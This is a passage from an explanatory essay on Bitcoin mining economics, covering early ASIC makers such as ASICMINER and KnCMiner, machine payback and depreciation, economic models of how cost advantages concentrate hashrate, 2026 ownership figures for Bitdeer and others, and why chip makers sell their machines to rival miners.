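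ASICMINER's peak share of the network is uncertain. OKX's *The Rise of Mining Circle (Part 2)*, a tutorial from a cryptocurrency exchange, puts it at about 40%, but cites no data, and its figure may include machines that ASICMINER had sold. A 40% share is possible. Bitcoin Magazine (2013) put the network at around 25 TH/s in February, when ASICMINER was about to install 800 boards with 64 chips each, which would have added about 17 TH/s. That would have been 40% of the enlarged network if nobody else had expanded, but customers of Avalon, another Chinese maker, were starting up their ASICs at the same time.

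The evidence for July is better. *ASICMINER Weekly Write-Up* (Aahzmundus, 2013), a newsletter by a follower of the company, estimated ASICMINER's share at 15.3% on July 3, 19.3% on July 10 and 13.2% on July 17. The swings may partly reflect luck in finding blocks, so their average of about 16% is a reasonable figure for the month.

To keep its 13% share, ASICMINER would have had to quadruple its capacity in two months. The last July estimate implies a network of about 230 TH/s. By mid-September, the network had reached about 914 TH/s, according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin mining difficulty soars as hashing power nudges 1 Petahash* (2013). With its mid-July capacity of 30 TH/s, ASICMINER's share would have fallen to 3.3%.

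ASICMINER was also paying out much of its income. Over the three July weeks, it paid about 11,300 bitcoins in dividends on the shares it had sold to the public. With its estimated share of the network, it would have mined about 12,000 in that time at the normal pace of blocks. The company also sold hardware, so it may still have had money to expand, but it wasn't putting everything it earned into machines.

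Full reinvestment might have been enough. Bitcoin traded at around $120 in those months, on Wang and Liu's figures, so nine weeks of mining with 13% of the network would have brought in about $3.6 million. Another 90 TH/s would have cost $2 million at the advance price of Butterfly Labs' mid-sized machine, or $4.9 million at the price of a small one. Taylor points instead to ASICMINER's trouble enlarging its data centre. It began selling boards from the data centre and then single-chip USB sticks, which transferred hashrate to its customers.

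Meanwhile, competitors brought out better chips. In mid-2013 BitFury produced a 55-nanometre design that used about a tenth as much energy per guess. Its first 40,000 chips had a combined capacity of 100 TH/s, more than three times ASICMINER's estimated capacity in mid-July. By January 2014, CoinDesk (2014) was describing ASICMINER's next chip as middle-of-the-pack, and ASICMINER, after less than a year as a leading miner, announced that it would move towards "pure chip distribution".

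ASICMINER's head start earned its early shareholders a great deal of money, even though the company couldn't turn it into a lasting share of the network. In October 2013 the shares traded at 4 bitcoins each, 40 times their original price, and the company had also been paying dividends.

### Other chip makers that mined for themselves

KnCMiner, a Swedish company, began by selling mining machines. It had a 28-nanometre chip by October 2013 and took in $25 million in the last two weeks of December, as CoinDesk reported. It later concentrated on its own mines and raised a total of $32 million in venture capital, according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Mining Firm KnCMiner Declares Bankruptcy*. The Swedish business site Breakit put its capacity at 80,000 TH/s after a final expansion. That would have been almost a third of the network in September 2014 but only 1.3% by July 2017.

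In January 2016, KnCMiner's chief executive, Sam Cole, said that the company was "cash flow positive" and investing heavily in growth. By the end of May it had filed for bankruptcy. Cole blamed the approaching halving of the block reward and competitors' "continued rapid capacity expansion". The company had designed its own chips, kept its machines and reinvested, but couldn't expand as fast as its rivals.

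HashFast and CoinTerra, two American makers of 28-nanometre machines, failed sooner. By the time their machines arrived, BitFury had already installed large numbers of its more energy-efficient chips, and HashFast's customers sued over late deliveries. A secretive Silicon Valley company called 21e6 planned to keep all the machines it made. By late 2015, under the name 21 Inc., it was selling a small "Bitcoin Computer" to the public, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *List of Bitcoin mining ASICs*.

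BitFury survived as both a chip maker and a miner. Its chief executive, Valery Vavilov, told Fortune (2016) that making its own hardware kept the company competitive. Vavilov put electricity at 90% to 95% of mining costs, whereas Prat and Walter's draft estimates put hardware at about two-thirds of the total. The figures may differ because BitFury got its chips much more cheaply than ordinary miners, or just because Vavilov meant running costs.

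Taylor counted more than 37 ASIC projects by 2017, with BitFury and Bitmain as the two main known contenders at the leading edge. By then, it had become common for companies to mine with chips they designed themselves because it saved time. A company that installs its own chips doesn't have to package them for customers, ship them or tune them to an advertised specification, so the chips start earning sooner.

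### What a few months were worth

Mining difficulty rose by an average of 13.7% every two weeks from Bitcoin's launch to mid-2017. Taylor calculates that at this rate a machine mines 56.7% of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months, 24.6% in the next three, and less than a fifth after that. A miner therefore lost about a quarter of a machine's lifetime bitcoins if it arrived one month late, and more than half if it arrived three months late.

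The losses were steeper in 2013. Between February and mid-September the network grew about 36-fold, so a machine's output of bitcoins shrank by around 40% a month. At the start of such a rush, though, a machine could pay for itself very quickly:

| Machine | Bought | Time to earn back its price |
|---|---|---|
| Radeon HD 6990 graphics card ($699) | July 2011 | 22 months |
| First Avalon ASIC ($1,299) | January 2013 | 9 days |
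| Butterfly Labs' smallest ASIC ($274) | July 2013 | Less than a month |
| Antminer U3S23H (about $34,800) | Early 2026 | 3.5 years, if revenue had stayed the same |

The figures for the graphics card and the Butterfly Labs machine come from Wang and Liu, and the nine-day figure comes from Bitcoin Magazine. The 2026 figure comes from Hashrate Index's price for the machine and its estimate that the machine would make $27.50 a day after electricity at six cents per kilowatt-hour. At the hashprice of December 6, 2026, the machine would make about $6.20 a day and take 15 years to earn back that price, although the machine's price has probably fallen since.

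Few buyers got the quick paybacks of 2013. Butterfly Labs had promised its machines for November 2012 and took nearly a year to work through its backlog. Avalon delivered earlier but soon raised the price of a machine from $1,299 in the first batch to about $1,600 in February and $5,500 in late March. Much of the value of being early thus went to the maker. Taylor notes that large miners negotiated to receive the first machines of each new batch, which left other customers with later, less profitable ones.

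### How long a machine stays profitable

Wang and Liu's graphics card stopped earning enough to pay for its electricity in the United States after 26 months. In Italy, where power cost more than twice as much, it rarely earned enough. Most early ASICs were profitable for less than six months, according to the blog post *Visualizing sidechains and tabulating the aggregate losses of UTXOs (bitcoins)* (2014).

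The best-known estimate of how long mining machines stay profitable comes from *Bitcoin's growing e-waste problem* (de Vries and Stoll, 2021), which based it on the hashrate, the bitcoin price and energy costs. Fortune (2021) gives the result as 1.29 years on average. Forkast reports from the same study that a machine can lose 35% of its profit potential in three months and about 80% in a year.

If machines last 16 months, a miner has to replace three-quarters of its fleet every year before it can grow. For a company with $60 million of machines, that implies $45 million a year in depreciation, but under the five-year schedule that mining companies use, it would record only $12 million. Its reported profit would be $33 million a year too high, and much of its apparent reinvestment would only replace lost earning power.

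The programmer Paul Butler reached a longer estimate, about four years for recent ASICs, by measuring how machines' bitcoin production declined over time. Rosenthal objects in *Depreciation* that Butler kept counting machines until they mined almost nothing, when their owners should have switched them off much earlier because of the electricity they used. Rosenthal therefore prefers de Vries and Stoll's method.

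Rosenthal is right about the method, but the 16-month result now looks too short. De Vries and Stoll thought that replacement was speeding up, but the efficiency gains that make machines obsolete have since slowed. MicroBT, a Chinese rival of Bitmain, introduced the 18.5 J/TH Whatsminer M66S in October 2023. More than three years later, with the hashprice far below its previous record low, that machine still earned enough to pay for its electricity at any price below 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Miners paying five cents could have kept it running until the last few weeks.

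A machine that earns enough to cover its electricity can still run for years without earning back its price. The U3S23H lost about 77% of its daily margin between Hashrate Index's estimate and December 2026, mainly because bitcoin's price collapsed. Accounts that spread the machine's cost over five years would have written off at most a fifth of it in that time.

### Who paid for the machines

The first ASIC makers had no ASIC revenue to reinvest, so they raised money from investors and customers. ASICMINER sold shares. Butterfly Labs took more than $250,000 in advance orders on the first day, about half of what it cost to prepare the chip for manufacture. Avalon also sold its machines in advance, and the buyer of BitFury's first chips financed their development. Some of these customers presumably paid with bitcoins they had mined, in which case mining revenue helped finance the next generation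 of hardware through their orders. Venture capitalists invested once the first ASICs had proved their worth.

Miners also began moving their new coins sooner. Wang and Liu found that miners who moved newly mined bitcoins did so after an average of 138 days in 2009, 19 days in 2011 and 1.5 days in 2013. The later figures partly reflect pools passing rewards on to their members, and miners may have moved coins for reasons other than buying machines. Still, the shorter holding times are consistent with Prat and Walter's finding that miners put a significant share of their rewards into equipment.

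In 2017, miners with cheap power could expand quickly using their mining revenue. The network ran at about 6 million TH/s in July, and enough new Antminer S9s to supply all of it would have cost about $930 million. At that month's bitcoin price, miners would earn that much in about seven months, before paying for electricity.

By 2026 that had become much harder. TheEnergyMag's *The Future of Bitcoin Mining Is Bigger Than Bitcoin* puts the hashrate at more than 900 million TH/s. Replacing all of it with U3S23H machines at $30 per TH/s would cost about $27 billion, or nearly four years of new coins at $44,000 each. Even with the cheapest machines that had a listed price, at $10.60 per TH/s, it would take about 16 months of new coins. By then miners were also spending most of their earnings on electricity.

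Publicly traded miners have therefore turned to investors and lenders. TheEnergyMag describes them as relying on structured debt, convertible notes (loans that lenders can exchange for shares) and infrastructure finance to expand. It gives no totals to compare with their revenue, so the exact balance between outside funding and revenue is unclear, but reinvested income has evidently not been enough for these companies. Miner A in the example above needed outside money for the same reason. Such money gives a company an advantage only if its rivals can't raise as much.

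## How far a cost advantage concentrates mining

ASICMINER and KnCMiner lost ground because competitors soon had machines as good as theirs. Cheap electricity can be a more durable advantage, since a rival can order the same machine but may not be able to get the same power contract. A miner with permanently lower costs should grow larger than the others, especially if it reinvests its higher profits. Economists who have modelled this find that small differences in cost lead to large differences in size, but that each miner's share stops growing at a level that depends on its cost, so the lowest-cost miner does not necessarily take over the network.

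### Pools, owners and chip makers

People who call mining concentrated may mean that a few pools find most blocks, a few companies own most machines, or a few manufacturers make most chips. *Bitcoin* (Arnosti and Weinberg, 2022) gives figures for all three. In March 2021, four pools found more than half of all blocks. Studies from 2017 and 2018 estimated that 8 to 11 large miners controlled most of the hashrate. Bitmain put its own share of the market for mining machines at 75% in 2018.

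Pool figures are the easiest to find, but they show the combined hashrate of a pool's members, not the size of any one miner. Members can move their machines to another pool whenever they like. The operator usually chooses which payments go into the pool's blocks. An operator with more than half of the network's hashrate could block other people's payments or spend the same coins twice, which miners call a 51% attack, but only for as long as the members stayed.

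A pool called GHash.io came close to that threshold in 2014. According to *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Alsabah, 2021), miners voiced concerns and left even though the pool apparently had no plans for an attack. They had good reason to leave, because an attack would have damaged confidence in the currency they earned. If one company had owned all the pool's machines, there would have been no independent miners to withdraw them.

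Cong, He and Li, whose work Capponi and colleagues discuss, give an economic reason why no single pool takes over. Larger pools charge higher fees, so they attract proportionally fewer new miners and grow more slowly. But Cong, He and Li assume many tiny, identical miners, so their argument doesn't show whether a few companies own most of the machines.

A large owner can also go unnoticed in pool figures by spreading machines over several pools. Bitmain owned two large pools and was the only investor in a third. Soon after this attracted attention, the number of blocks of unknown origin rose sharply, and Arnosti and Weinberg think some of these blocks probably came from large pools.

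### How a lower cost leads to a larger share

Arnosti and Weinberg model mining as a proportional contest to explain who owns the machines. Each miner has its own cost per unit of hashrate, unlike the identical miners in Ma, Gans and Tourky's model. This cost includes the machine, electricity, cooling, land and labour. Each miner runs the amount of hashrate that earns it the most profit, given what the others run.

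Suppose again that 100 units of hashrate share $1,000 a day, so each earns $10. A miner with 10 units adds one more. With 101 units in the network, each earns $9.90, so the new unit brings in $9.90 but the miner's other ten units lose about 10 cents each. Its revenue therefore rises by only $8.91. A miner with 50 units would lose 10 cents on each of those and gain only $4.95. For small additions, the rule is:

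extra revenue from one more unit = revenue per unit × (1 – miner's share)

The miner adds hashrate until the extra revenue equals the cost of another unit. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives:

miner's share = 1 – (miner's cost ÷ revenue per unit)

Revenue per unit is the break-even cost, because a miner whose cost is higher loses money. A miner's share of the network equals the percentage by which its cost is below break-even. If the break-even cost is $10, a miner whose cost is $9 will own 10% of the network, and one whose cost is $8 will own 20%.

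The profit follows from the same figures. The miner with a cost of $9 makes $1 on each of its 10 units, or $10 a day, which is 1% of the total reward. In general:

miner's profit = (miner's share)² × total reward

The share enters twice because a miner with lower costs both runs more units and earns more on each.

The break-even cost is the hashprice in other units, so it can be calculated from public data. On October 13, 2020, miners earned about $11.6 million from a network running at 144.3 exahashes per second (an exahash is a million trillion guesses), or $0.93 for each exahash computed that day. A miner who paid $0.88 would be 5.4% below break-even and so should own 5.4% of the network, with a profit of about $34,000 a day. One who paid $0.83 should own 10.8% and make about $134,000 a day. The second miner's costs are less than 6% below the first's, but its hashrate is twice as large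 and its profit four times as large.

The break-even cost depends on every miner's costs, because the shares have to add up to 100%. It equals the sum of all active miners' costs divided by one less than the number of active miners. If three miners have costs of $8, $9 and $10, break-even is $13.50 and they own 41%, 33% and 26% of the network. If the first miner cuts its cost to $7, break-even falls to $13 and the shares become 46%, 31% and 23%. A fourth miner could then enter only with a cost below $13.

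As the number of miners grows, the amount by which a miner's costs can exceed the average shrinks quickly. Capponi and colleagues calculate that when 20 miners are active in a model of this kind, the least efficient one can have costs at most about 5% above the average. Miners with higher costs have to leave, which is why Arnosti and Weinberg call mining a natural oligopoly, a market that a few large firms come to dominate without colluding.

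The argument against pulling away assumes that everyone pays the same price, and this result partly relaxes that assumption. A miner with a lasting cost advantage gets a larger share of the network, but that share stops growing. If its costs are 10% below break-even, then once it owns 10% of the network, another machine would bring in less than it costs. However much cash the miner has, it would do better to pay out its profits than to reinvest them. To reach 20%, it would need costs 20% below break-even, and to own most of the network, it would need costs less than half of break-even.

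A miner that did exceed half of the network's hashrate would also compete less aggressively. Capponi and colleagues show that when a rival's costs rise, a miner with less than half of the hashrate expands, whereas a miner with more than half reduces its own hashrate, though its share still rises because the rival cuts back further.

### What concentration does to profits

Adding up the miners' profits gives a simple result for the whole industry. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares, which is close to 0 when there are many tiny firms and 1 when there is a monopoly. Since each miner's profit is its squared share times the total reward:

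total profit ÷ total revenue = HHI

Suppose ten miners each own 5% of the network and thousands of tiny miners own the rest. The ten large miners' squared shares add up to 0.025, and the tiny ones add almost nothing, so profits are about 2.5% of revenue. At a bitcoin price of $44,000, that would be about $180 million of the $7.2 billion in annual revenue. The example is fairly realistic for 2017, when a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that 11 large organisations had just over half of professional miners' hashrate.

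Many earlier papers, including Ma, Gans and Tourky's, assume that miners spend the entire reward and make no profit. Arnosti and Weinberg quote a 2018 article by Alex de Vries, which held that in equilibrium "not even Bitmain" should be able to make a profit, and call the reasoning faulty. The disagreement is about whether newcomers can match the established miners' costs. In Arnosti and Weinberg's model, ten identical miners would make a total profit of 10% of revenue, while a thousand would make 0.1%. So if anyone could enter at the same cost, profits would fall towards zero. But if only a few miners have access to very cheap power, others stop entering while those few are still making a profit.

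In the ten-miner example, assuming zero profit is roughly right for the industry as a whole but much less accurate for the large miners, which earn nearly all of the profit. A miner's profit margin equals its share of the network, so each of the ten would keep 5 cents of every dollar of revenue.

The two views also lead to different estimates of Bitcoin's electricity use. The website Digiconomist assumes that miners spend all their revenue, with a certain percentage going to electricity, and divides that electricity bill by an average power price. Allowing for profits would lower the estimate by 2.5% in the example. Arnosti and Weinberg expect a further reduction because the largest miners have the cheapest power, but cheaper power seems to raise the estimate, since the same bill buys more kilowatt-hours.

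Some simplifications in Arnosti and Weinberg's model affect its results more than others. The model describes a single moment and doesn't separate the price of a machine from the cost of running it. It also leaves out economies of scale, such as bulk discounts and the fixed cost of building a data centre. They argue that economies of scale would make ownership even more concentrated.

### Limits on power and machines

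Capponi, Ólafsson and Alsabah think the model overstates concentration because it lets the miner with the lowest costs expand without limit at the same cost per unit. In the model, if the reward doubled, the efficient miners would double their fleets and everyone else would stay out, so the reward affects neither the number of miners nor their shares. Actual miners buy cheap electricity under contracts that cap how much they can use. They also have to wait for machines, and Bitmain at one point doubled its prices and sold out months ahead.

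In Capponi and colleagues' model, each further unit of hashrate therefore costs a miner more than the last. A miner expands until:

extra revenue from one more unit = basic cost + (tightness of the limits × miner's own hashrate)

The largest miner has the lowest basic cost but also pays the largest surcharge for growing. The rule for shares becomes:

miner's share = percentage below break-even ÷ (1 + a term that rises with the tightness of the limits)

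If there are no limits, the extra term is zero and this is Arnosti and Weinberg's result.

To see how much difference the limits make, Capponi and colleagues fitted their model to the Bitcoin network between January 2020 and April 2021. Miners shared about $20 million a day, and the network ran at 120 million terahashes per second (TH/s). They assumed 20 miners with evenly spaced costs. The cheapest ran an efficient Bitmain machine on electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour, and the most expensive only just broke even. With those costs, the formulas give the following shares, before anyone buys new machines:

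| Miner | Basic cost per TH/s per day | Share without limits | Share with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 3.6 cents | 42% | 10.0% |
| 2nd | 4.2 cents | 31% | 9.5% |
| 3rd | 4.9 cents | 19% | 8.9% |
| 4th | 5.6 cents | 8% | 8.4% |
| 5th | 6.3 cents | None | 7.9% |
| 10th | 9.8 cents | None | 5.3% |
| 20th | 16.7 cents | None | None |

Without limits, four miners provide all of the network's hashrate. When limits apply, the lowest-cost miner has only a tenth of the hashrate, even though its costs are 79% below break-even.

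The table shows only how much such limits could matter, because Capponi and colleagues didn't measure how tight the limits are. They chose the value that made the model's total hashrate match the real one, given costs that were partly assumed. The model may also exaggerate the cheapest miner's advantage, because that miner's basic cost includes only electricity.

Because miners can expand only so far, concentration also depends on the size of the reward. When the reward rises, small miners can expand and new ones can enter, while large miners are already short of cheap power. The least efficient miners are the first to quit when it falls. After the reward halved in 2020, reports from China described small mining farms shutting down or switching to other cryptocurrencies.

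### Whether new machines help laggards catch up

Capponi and colleagues also let miners replace old machines with the latest model, and find that this makes ownership more equal because miners with outdated machines have more to gain from upgrading. Suppose mining costs 4 cents per unit with only the newest machines, while one miner's cost is 5 cents and another's is 8. If upgrading closes half the gap between each miner's cost and 4 cents, which is the most that Capponi and colleagues consider reasonable, the miners' costs fall to 4.5 and 6 cents. The difference between them shrinks from 3 cents to 1.5, and the second miner gains share.

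The result depends heavily on the assumption that every miner closes the same fraction of its gap. Capponi and colleagues assume that upgrading is more expensive for inefficient miners, but only in proportion to what they stand to gain. The published 2023 version of *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* states that investment spreads out ownership "unless larger miners have a significant comparative advantage in acquiring new hardware".

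Large miners have often had such an advantage. Taylor found that they negotiated to receive the first machines of each batch. In the 2017 Cambridge survey of 48 mining organisations, small miners worried much more than large ones about finding the capital to keep upgrading. In a follow-up the next year, small miners complained that it was becoming harder to get the latest machines in time. Both surveys suggest that upgrading was harder for small miners, who benefit from it most in the model, but neither shows whether the advantage of large miners was big enough to reverse the result.

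### The evidence on hashrate and rewards

In Capponi and colleagues' model, with a fixed number of miners, hashrate grows with the square root of the reward, so doubling the reward would raise hashrate by about 41%. Hashrate would double if miners could expand freely at a constant cost.

They tested this on data from January 2017 to April 2021 by comparing the hashrate's growth over three months with the reward's growth over the previous three. An exponent of 1 would mean that the hashrate grows in proportion to the reward, and 0.5 would mean that it grows with the reward's square root. The estimate was 0.29, so doubling the reward went with a hashrate about 22% higher a quarter later, on top of growth of about 25% a quarter that happened regardless. Using the bitcoin price instead of the reward gave an exponent of 0.34.

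The weak response fits the idea that miners can't expand at will, but it has other possible explanations. Miners may have to wait for the machines they order. In 2018, bitcoin lost over 80% of its peak value, yet the hashrate kept climbing until near the end of the year, probably because miners had ordered machines during the preceding boom. Prat and Walter's model has no capacity limits but can also produce a weak response, because miners buy nothing while revenue is below the level at which a new machine breaks even. The 102 observations also overlap, since Capponi and colleagues calculated a three-month growth rate every two weeks, and the period contains only about 17 separate quarters.

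A delay of one quarter is also weak evidence of how large a low-cost miner could become over several years. A miner that has used up one power contract can sign another or build elsewhere, so the limits may slow its growth more than they cap its eventual size.

The test doesn't measure who owns the machines, either. However, the published version reports that the data support a second prediction, that ownership of mining becomes more concentrated when the reward falls and less concentrated when it rises. If that pattern holds, the price collapse of late 2026 should concentrate mining among fewer owners.

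### Who owned the machines in 2026

Nobody has a full list of who owns the network's hashrate, but publicly traded miners report theirs. In March 2026, Bitdeer had about 7% of the network (Fortune, *Bitdeer*) and CleanSpark had roughly 5% (Fortune, *CleanSpark*). Bitmain co-founder Jihan Wu founded Bitdeer, which separated from Bitmain in 2021 and makes its own ASICs.

Bitdeer has grown quickly. The table combines figures from EconoTimes' *Bitdeer’s September Bitcoin Output Rises 200% From Year Earlier* (2026) with the 13,500 new bitcoins that all miners together create in 30 days.

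| | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdeer's hashrate at its own sites (exahashes per second) | 35.0 | 82.3 |
| Bitcoins mined | 452 | 1,355 |
| Share of all new bitcoins | 3.3% | 10.0% |

The two measures agree fairly well. The network ran at just over 1,000 exahashes per second in the week to October 22, according to NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Hashrate Reclaims One Zettahash As Mining Competition Rebounds* (2026), so Bitdeer's own sites supplied about 8% of the total. The bitcoin count also includes Bitdeer machines in other companies' data centres.

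A miner can thus triple its share in a year, even though its competitors can buy machines too. In October 2025, Bitdeer ranked only fifth among publicly traded miners, behind MARA, IREN, CleanSpark and Cango. TheEnergyMag's *Bitdeer Overtakes Riot as Fifth-Largest Bitcoin Miner After SEALMINER Expansion* (2025) reports that Bitdeer credited its growth to its own SEALMINER machines and new sites in Norway and Bhutan.

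Bitdeer's growth looks partly like the catching up that Capponi and colleagues describe. In mid-2025, its machines used an average of 25.7 J/TH, well behind the best on sale. A year later the average was 15.8 J/TH, according to its second-quarter results (Bitdeer, 2026). But Bitdeer also makes its own machines, which is the kind of advantage in acquiring hardware that could reverse the result Capponi and colleagues found. Bitdeer started with less efficient machines but had privileged access to new ones, so its growth supports both their result and this exception to it.

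Bitdeer's profits don't fit Arnosti and Weinberg's model well. The company mined 3,855 bitcoins in the third quarter, or 9.3% of the total, so by their formula it should have kept about 9% of its mining revenue as profit. EconoTimes' *Bitdeer Posts $320.7 Million in Third-Quarter Revenue as Net Loss Widens* (2026) reports a gross margin of 3.4%, down from 23.4% a year earlier, and a net loss of $125.5 million. These figures include its AI cloud business, and accounting profit differs from the model's profit. Still, margins rise with share in the model, while Bitdeer's margin fell as its share rose.

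Bitdeer didn't pay for its expansion out of profits. Much of its cost was depreciation on machines it had already bought, so it still had cash coming in, and its adjusted earnings before such charges were $69.6 million. It also drew down its bitcoin reserves from 1,502 in mid-2025 to 47 at the end of September 2026.

A miner's electricity cost alone is a poor guide to its share of the network. Bitdeer paid an average of 4.4 cents per kilowatt-hour in the second quarter, which at 15.8 J/TH comes to $16.70 a day per petahash per second. That was 12% below the hashprice on December 6, and the 12% is close to Bitdeer's actual share only by coincidence. On November 30, when the hashprice was $25.70, the same electricity cost was 35% below it, which would imply that Bitdeer had about a third of the network, far more than it had. The formula applies only when the cost is the full cost of mining,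 including machines, and miners have had time to adjust to the market.

The known shares put rough bounds on the industry's concentration. If Bitdeer has 10%, CleanSpark still has 5% and every other miner is tiny, the HHI is about 0.013. If the rest of the network belongs to miners as large as Bitdeer but no larger, the HHI is about 0.095. In Arnosti and Weinberg's model, total profits would therefore be about 1% to 10% of revenue. Even 0.095 is far below the 0.31 implied by the earlier example of 20 miners without capacity limits, so real miners either face such limits or have more similar costs than Capponi and colleagues assumed.

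Demand for AI sites may now change these shares more than differences in mining costs do. PRISM MarketView's *CleanSpark and Core Scientific Bet Big on AI* (2026) reports that Core Scientific will stop mining by December 31, 2026, and that CleanSpark has signed a $6.6 billion AI lease. If CleanSpark stopped mining and nobody replaced its machines, Bitdeer's share would rise from 10% to 10.5% without any new investment.

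Bitdeer may also reduce its mining, as it is considering converting its 563-megawatt site in Rockdale, Texas, from cryptocurrency to AI. At the company's average efficiency, the site has enough power for about 36 exahashes per second, more than Bitdeer's own sites were running in September 2025.

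## Why a few firms came to make the mining chips, and why they sold them to rivals

Bitdeer is one of the few miners that make their own machines. Almost all the others buy from three companies that started in China: Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan. These companies sell most of their machines to other miners, even though some of them also run large mining operations and could use the machines to earn money themselves. If they kept their best machines, miners would no longer have equal access to hardware, which is one of the reasons why a miner can't get further ahead of the others by reinvesting.

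### Three manufacturers

The most detailed account of a chip maker's business comes from the draft prospectus Bitmain published in September 2018, when it hoped to sell shares in Hong Kong. Caixin Global's *Top Crypto Mining-Equipment Maker Gears Up for IPO* (2018) reports that the prospectus put Bitmain's market share at 74.5%. According to Ledger Insights, the consulting firm Frost & Sullivan estimated this figure from 2017 sales of ASIC machines for all cryptocurrencies. SiliconANGLE (2018) describes Bitmain's share as hard to determine but often estimated at 70% to 80%.

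The next good figures are for June 2024, from Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge digital mining industry report* (2025). In its survey of 46 mining firms, Bitmain's machines produced 82.0% of the firms' hashrate, MicroBT's 15.0%, Canaan's 2.1%, and all other makers' combined less than 1%.

Bitmain's 74.5% is its share of one year's sales, while the 82% is its share of all the machines that miners owned, including old ones, so the two figures don't show that its share rose. The survey covered about 48% of the network. Three-quarters of the mining it recorded was in the United States and none was in China, so MicroBT or Canaan could have a larger share among the miners it missed.

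As a rough check, Canaan sold about 12 exahashes per second (EH/s) of machines in the first half of 2025, according to TheEnergyMag's *Arms Race Flips* (2025). At that pace it would have sold 24 EH/s in a year when the network grew by about 270 EH/s. That would be at most 9% of new machines, and probably much less, because miners also bought machines to replace old ones.

Even with these uncertainties, production is far more concentrated than mining. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is about 0.70 for manufacturers, based on the Cambridge shares, and 0.1 or less for the owners of the machines. Concentrated production also creates a risk. Arnosti and Weinberg mention a backdoor, found in 2017, that would have let Bitmain shut down any Antminer it had made.

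### Why so few makers survived

Designing a chip costs a great deal, however many are sold. Suppose a new mining chip costs $30 million to design and miners buy 500,000 machines. A maker with 82% of the sales has to recover $73 of the design cost per machine, while one with 2.1% has to recover about $2,860. In early 2025, a Bitmain Antminer S21 Pro cost about $6,300, so the smaller maker would find it very hard to match Bitmain's price. Early ASIC makers could enter the market with an old manufacturing process and a few hundred thousand dollars, but by 2024 the best mining chips used a 3-nanometre process, among the most advanced available.

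Makers also depend on foundries, the factories that manufacture chips for other companies. Warren, in *Notes on Mining and ASICs Markets*, describes mining-chip makers in 2021 competing for foundry capacity with products such as iPhones. A maker that can't get capacity has nothing to sell, however good its design. TheEnergyMag reports that makers can't easily pause their orders without risking their long-term relationship with the foundry. This favours companies that can afford to keep paying for chips during a slump.

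Buyers, for their part, have little reason to stay loyal to a maker. Every guess has the same chance of winning, so miners mostly compare costs. In Warren's model, a miner chooses the machine with the lowest total of:

cost per unit of hashrate = machine price + (energy use × electricity price)

This leaves some room for several makers, because miners pay different prices for electricity. Warren gives an example with three machines, here in dollars:

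| | Price | Energy use | Total if electricity costs $0.50 | Total if it costs $2 | Total if it costs $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | $7 | 5 | $9.50 | $17 | $27 |
| Second machine | $8 | 4 | $10 | $16 | $24 |
| Third machine | $11 | 3 | $12.50 | $17 | $23 |

The second machine is the best choice for any miner whose electricity costs between $1 and $3. If its maker raised the price to $8.25, it would lose only the miners near the two ends of that range. Smaller makers could survive in the same way, for instance by selling cheap machines to miners with very cheap electricity.

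### Why the best maker sells

Arnosti and Weinberg quote the head of the blockchain company Sia, who described chip makers as "selling money printing machines" and argued that buyers should ask why. A common answer is that chip makers aren't good at finding cheap electricity. Arnosti and Weinberg argue that even a maker with the cheapest electricity has a reason to sell, because customers it turns away can buy from the next-best maker.

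The model has two stages. First, each company sets a price for selling its machines to others. Then each company decides how much hashrate to run, using whichever machines are cheapest. This second stage is the proportional contest that produced the formulas for miners' shares and profits.

Suppose three companies compete for $1,000 a day, with these costs per unit of hashrate per day:

| | Cost of making hardware | Running cost | Total with own hardware |
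|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | $1 | $3 | $4 |
| Company B | $2 | $6 | $8 |
| Company C | $8 | $8 | $16 |

C can't compete using its own machines, but it could if it bought them from A or B. If A asks $3 for a machine, B can offer one for $2.50 and take the sale. A can then offer $2.40, and so on until the price reaches $2, where B no longer makes a profit but A still makes $1 per machine. Economists call this kind of undercutting between sellers of identical products Bertrand competition. In the model, A ends up supplying everyone, including B, at a price no higher than B's own cost.

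A also mines, because its costs are the lowest. Arnosti and Weinberg show that a maker that both mines and sells always charges the second-best maker's cost, which is $2 here.

A maker with high running costs might charge less for its machines to convince customers that it won't mine too. Customers buy fewer machines if they expect the maker to mine, and they can't check a promise not to, because the network doesn't record who owns the machines. By cutting its price, the maker can get customers to run so many machines that mining would be unprofitable for the maker itself, which gives them a reason to believe the promise.

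### When keeping the chips pays

Arnosti and Weinberg also use these costs to show that the best maker sometimes does better if nobody sells. The dollar amounts here are scaled up from theirs, which leaves the shares unchanged:

| | Nobody sells | A sells at $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even cost | $12 | $11 |
| A's share of the network | 66.7% | 63.6% |
| B's share | 33.3% | 27.3% |
| C's share | None | 9.1% |
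| A's profit from mining | $444 | $405 |
| A's profit from sales | None | $33 |
| A's total profit | $444 | $438 |

A therefore earns 0.444 of the reward when nobody sells and 0.438 when it sells. Selling brings in $33 but lets C compete, which cuts A's mining profit by $39.

A can't get the $444 by refusing to sell, though. If B offers machines at $2, C buys from B and enters anyway. A then loses the $39 without earning the $33, and ends up with $405. Keeping the chips is profitable only if B keeps its chips too. In this example B is willing to, because selling to C would reduce its mining income by more than the sale would bring in. The model therefore has two possible outcomes, one with sales and one without.

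The outcome without sales requires an unusual combination of costs. Companies that don't mine must have hardware costs at least as high as those of every company that does. Otherwise, a non-miner with lower hardware costs could sell machines to an active miner. If three or more companies mine, the non-miners must also have higher running costs than every active miner. Otherwise, an active miner could profit by selling machines to a non-miner at a large markup.

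But unless the active miners' hardware costs are identical, at least one company that doesn't mine must have running costs low enough to mine profitably with any active miner's machines. The threat that this company would start mining stops the active miners from selling machines to each other.

In practice, this means every company with low running costs would also have to make chips cheaply enough to mine profitably. That isn't the case in Bitcoin mining, where many companies have cheap electricity but don't make their own chips, which makes them attractive customers. Arnosti and Weinberg add that if makers could charge each customer a different price, the best maker would always gain by selling to another active miner.

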